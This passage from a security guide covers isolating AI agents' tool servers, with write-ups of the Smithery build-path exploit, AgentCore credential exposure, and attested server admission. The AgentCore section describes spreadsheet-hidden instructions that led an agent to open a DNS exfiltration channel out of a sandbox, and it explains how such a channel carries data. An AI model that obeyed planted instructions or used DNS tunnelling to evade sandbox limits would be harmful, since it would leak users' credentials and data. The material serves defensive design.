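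Searching responses for the credential is harder than it looks, because the service may return it in another form. Under HTTP's Basic authentication, for example, the broker joins a user name and password with a colon and encodes the result in Base64. For the user `bot`:

```text
Password in the broker's store:   sesame-42
Value in the request header:      Ym90OnNlc2FtZS00Mg==
```

A filter that looks for `sesame-42` will miss the encoded value, which anyone can decode. The broker can search for both, but another page might show the header in a third encoding or split it across two lines.

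Some services also let the holder of a token create new ones. If the assistant requests a new token, the response contains a valid secret that the broker can't recognize because it has no record of it.

The list of permitted actions protects against both problems. The broker never requests the diagnostic page or calls the function that creates tokens, because neither is on the list for Alice's assistant. For permitted actions, returning only the expected fields, such as each bug's number and title, is safer than deleting known secrets from a complete response. Deleting secrets is still worthwhile as a second precaution, but a broker that allows any path on an approved host relies on it too heavily.

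### Between the tenants of a shared broker

Even if a hosted platform runs each customer's tool server on a separate machine, an attacker who controls the program that manages the machines could still reach every customer's server. In 2025, GitGuardian found a way to take control of that program at Smithery, a registry that also hosts tool servers.

A developer submitted a server to Smithery as a GitHub repository. Smithery built a container image from it and ran the image on a cloud platform, fly.io. The repository included a configuration file with these build settings:

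```yaml
build:
  dockerfile: "Dockerfile"
  dockerBuildPath: "."
```

`dockerfile` names the build instructions, which the developer writes. `dockerBuildPath` names the folder those instructions may use, and the dot stands for the repository itself. Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the repository. The researchers set `dockerBuildPath` to the folder above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran Smithery's builds. Their build instructions could then read the files there and send them to an outside address.

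One file contained a token that Docker used to sign in to fly.io's image store. But fly.io uses the same type of token for storing images and for controlling machines, and Smithery's token had permission for both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted tool servers and some of which were parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers ran a command with full administrator rights on one machine. They also recorded the traffic arriving at a hosted server and found a client's API key in it.

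GitGuardian found the build flaw on 10 June and reported the complete attack to Smithery on 13 June. Smithery deployed a partial fix and replaced the token the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

The researchers write in their summary that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", but they demonstrated control of only a small number of the thousands the token could control. They also extrapolated from one captured key to claim that thousands of customers' secrets were at risk. This is reasonable, since the same commands would have worked on the other machines. Most hosted servers used long-lived keys, so stolen copies would have kept working after Smithery replaced its own token.

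Checking the folder blocks this particular attack, but a narrower token would have limited the damage from any leak in the build system. If Smithery had built each submission on a temporary machine, with a token that could only upload that submission's image, a hostile developer would have gained control of only their own server.

#### Agents in one company's account

Agents that belong to the same customer also need separation. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack on AgentCore that the security company Zenity published in October 2026. Someone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including its source code, private conversations and stored API keys.

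The default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which BeyondTrust (2026) criticized, gave agents too much access. They could read all of the account's stored files and every secret in AWS's vault. A public chatbot and an internal finance agent with this role could therefore expose each other's data even if they ran in separate microVMs.

Zenity found that AWS had narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September, and that the first step of the attack had been harder since February. AWS does not consider the attack a vulnerability. This position is defensible because customers can choose their own roles, but many will keep a default that works. In December, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These make it easier to assign narrow permissions, but an administrator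 can still give every agent the same broad ones.

### Between the server and the network

An attacker inside a sandbox usually needs a way to send data out. The administrator can block all outgoing connections except those to listed hosts. A server that converts dates needs no outgoing connections, and the repository server needs to connect only to the repository service. The list also stops most server-side request forgery.

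AWS advertised the "Sandbox" mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that it still allowed DNS lookups, which were enough to communicate with the outside.

When a program looks up a name, the local DNS server forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker owns `attacker.example`, a lookup for `[stolen text].attacker.example` delivers the text to the attacker, even though the program never connects to the attacker's machine. The address in the reply can carry instructions back. Each part of a DNS name can hold 63 characters, so one lookup can often carry a whole API key. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, instructions hidden in a spreadsheet file led an agent to run code that opened such a channel. The researchers then typed commands into the sandbox remotely and copied test files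 from the account's storage.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it that month, and decided in December to correct the documentation instead. It explained that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3, its storage service, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode, a private network they configure themselves. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the DNS route on 15 April.

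AWS had to let the sandbox find the storage service, since the sandbox would otherwise be useless to customers who keep their data there. But a customer who had read "complete isolation" had no reason to set up a private network, and the April repair indicates that AWS could provide isolation without cutting off storage.

The security company Palo Alto Networks found the same gap. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) adds that the internal address that supplies credentials in AgentCore did not require a session token until AWS fixed it. When a token is required, a program must first obtain one through a special type of request and then present it. A tool that an attacker has tricked into fetching a web address usually can't do that. Code running inside the sandbox can complete both steps, as BeyondTrust's September attack did, so the requirement doesn't stop an attacker who can run code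 there.

Data can also leak through a host on the allowed list. A repository server that can contact only the repository service can still publish the billing code in a public repository there. A rule that permits an entire cloud storage service may let a server reach the attacker's account on it. Where the service allows it, the administrator should restrict the connection to the company's account as well as to the host.

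### Admitting only attested tool servers

Isolation contains a hostile server after it starts. Attested admission aims to keep it from being used at all, by making the host demand a signed statement about a server before calling its tools. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a version for MCP in which each server publishes a document like this shortened example at a fixed web address:

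```json
{
  "id": "mcp.example.issues",
  "publisher": "example-corp",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["issues.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-corp-2026",
  "signature": "[signature over the other fields]"
}
```

`clearance` is the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. The host has its own list of trusted signing keys, which it locks at startup so that nobody can add a key while it runs. It checks that one of those keys signed the document, that the key has not expired, that the key's owner may approve servers at that clearance level, and that the clearance is high enough for the task. It also checks that the document came from a host named in `netAllowedHosts`, so that an attacker cannot reuse an honest server's document elsewhere.

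The host keeps a list of permitted tool names for each admitted server and blocks calls to any other tool before sending a request. If the list for a mail server contains only `search_threads` and `create_draft`, an injected instruction to delete the mailbox fails even if the server has a tool for it.

Metere works for Enclawed, which ships this system in its own agent software, and he tested it himself. The main adversarial tests included 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid documents. The system rejected all of them and accepted the two valid documents. He then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate 27,025 different tool names that were not on the list and 14,378 different forged documents. The system rejected every one without sending a request.

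The large numbers of attempts add little to the small tests. An exact-match check rejects every name that is not on the list, whether an attacker tries ten or a million, and the model had no signing key, so it could not produce a valid signature. Metere notes that the result does not depend on how capable the model is. The campaign is evidence that the code does what its design requires, but it does not measure how often attested servers turn out to be harmful. The tests were more useful for exposing a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong host.

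Metere acknowledges the main limit, that a correctly admitted server can misuse the tools it is allowed to offer. An attacker who had controlled the servers on Smithery could have left their addresses and signed documents unchanged. A signature would not have exposed LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 of October 2026 either, because the project's official release system built and signed it. A server can also keep the permitted name `list_issues` and change what the tool does. Signing keys can have an expiry date, but the documents have none, and the proposal does not yet include a quick way to revoke a compromised key.

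Few hosts could enforce the scheme today, because public tool servers don't publish these documents. That includes Google's Gmail server, which Metere built the system to use. For such servers, Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration and the list of permitted tools. In a live test with Gmail, the host sent a permitted call and blocked one that was not on the list. Alice's company could adopt the tool list immediately, because the list needs no cooperation from the server's operator.

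### What one break-in exposes at Alice's company

Suppose the gateway at Alice's company now serves 50 employees and 12 services. An attacker breaks into the repository tool server while it is handling a request from Bob's assistant, copies every credential within reach and leaves. The company discovers the theft ten days (240 hours) later and revokes the stolen credentials that still work.

One way to compare designs is to count access-hours, where one access-hour is an attacker's use of one employee's access to one service for one hour:

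```text
access-hours = accounts × services × hours
```

With shared credentials, one token gives access to everything that any of the 50 employees can reach at that service. The per-user tokens in the comparison expire after one hour, and the refresh tokens that renew them stay at the gateway, where the tool server cannot access them.

| Arrangement | Accounts | Services | Hours | Access-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
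| Shared credentials, all tool servers on the gateway's machine | 50 | 12 | 240 | 144,000 |
| Shared credentials, a sandbox for each service | 50 | 1 | 240 | 12,000 |
| One-hour tokens for each user, a sandbox for each service | up to 50 | 1 | up to 1 | up to 50 |
| One-hour tokens for each user, a sandbox for each user and service | 1 | 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 |

Running each service in its own sandbox reduces the exposure by a factor of 12, because the repository server can no longer read the other 11 credentials. Short-lived tokens reduce it by a factor of at least 240. Giving each user a separate sandbox reduces it by a factor of up to 50, because one user's sandbox never contains another user's token.

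The count weights all access equally, so it understates the difference in Bob's case. His own token gives access only to the documentation repository. The shared token also gives access to the billing code, so with sharing, a break-in through a contractor's assistant exposes the same data as one through Alice's.

In another respect, the count overstates the benefit of short-lived tokens, because an attacker can copy a repository within an hour and keep the copy after the token expires. Credential injection would limit the damage more than a short lifetime does. The attacker could not take the token out of the sandbox and would have to make every request from inside it, where the broker can refuse and log the request.

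The result also depends on how the attacker got in. If the attacker stays in Bob's sandbox and the company never rebuilds it, the attacker gets each new token, and the exposure can rise to 240 access-hours. Discarding the sandbox after each session prevents this. A malicious update is worse, because the same hostile code runs in every employee's repository sandbox. Over ten days it could collect up to 50 × 1 × 240 = 12,000 access-hours, as many as with a shared credential in a sandbox. The company would still recover more easily, since the last stolen tokens would expire within an hour after it removed the update.

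A separate sandbox for every user and service could mean 600 sandboxes, which cost money and take work to maintain. A company might reasonably reserve them for the services that hold its most sensitive data and let employees share a sandbox for the rest.

None of the four arrangements limits the damage from a break-in at the gateway itself. Even with per-user tokens, the gateway stores the refresh tokens for all 600 combinations of employee and service, so an intruder who runs commands there for ten days again has 144,000 access-hours. The gateway should therefore run on its own machine, with no tool servers, no user-supplied filters and as little other code as possible.
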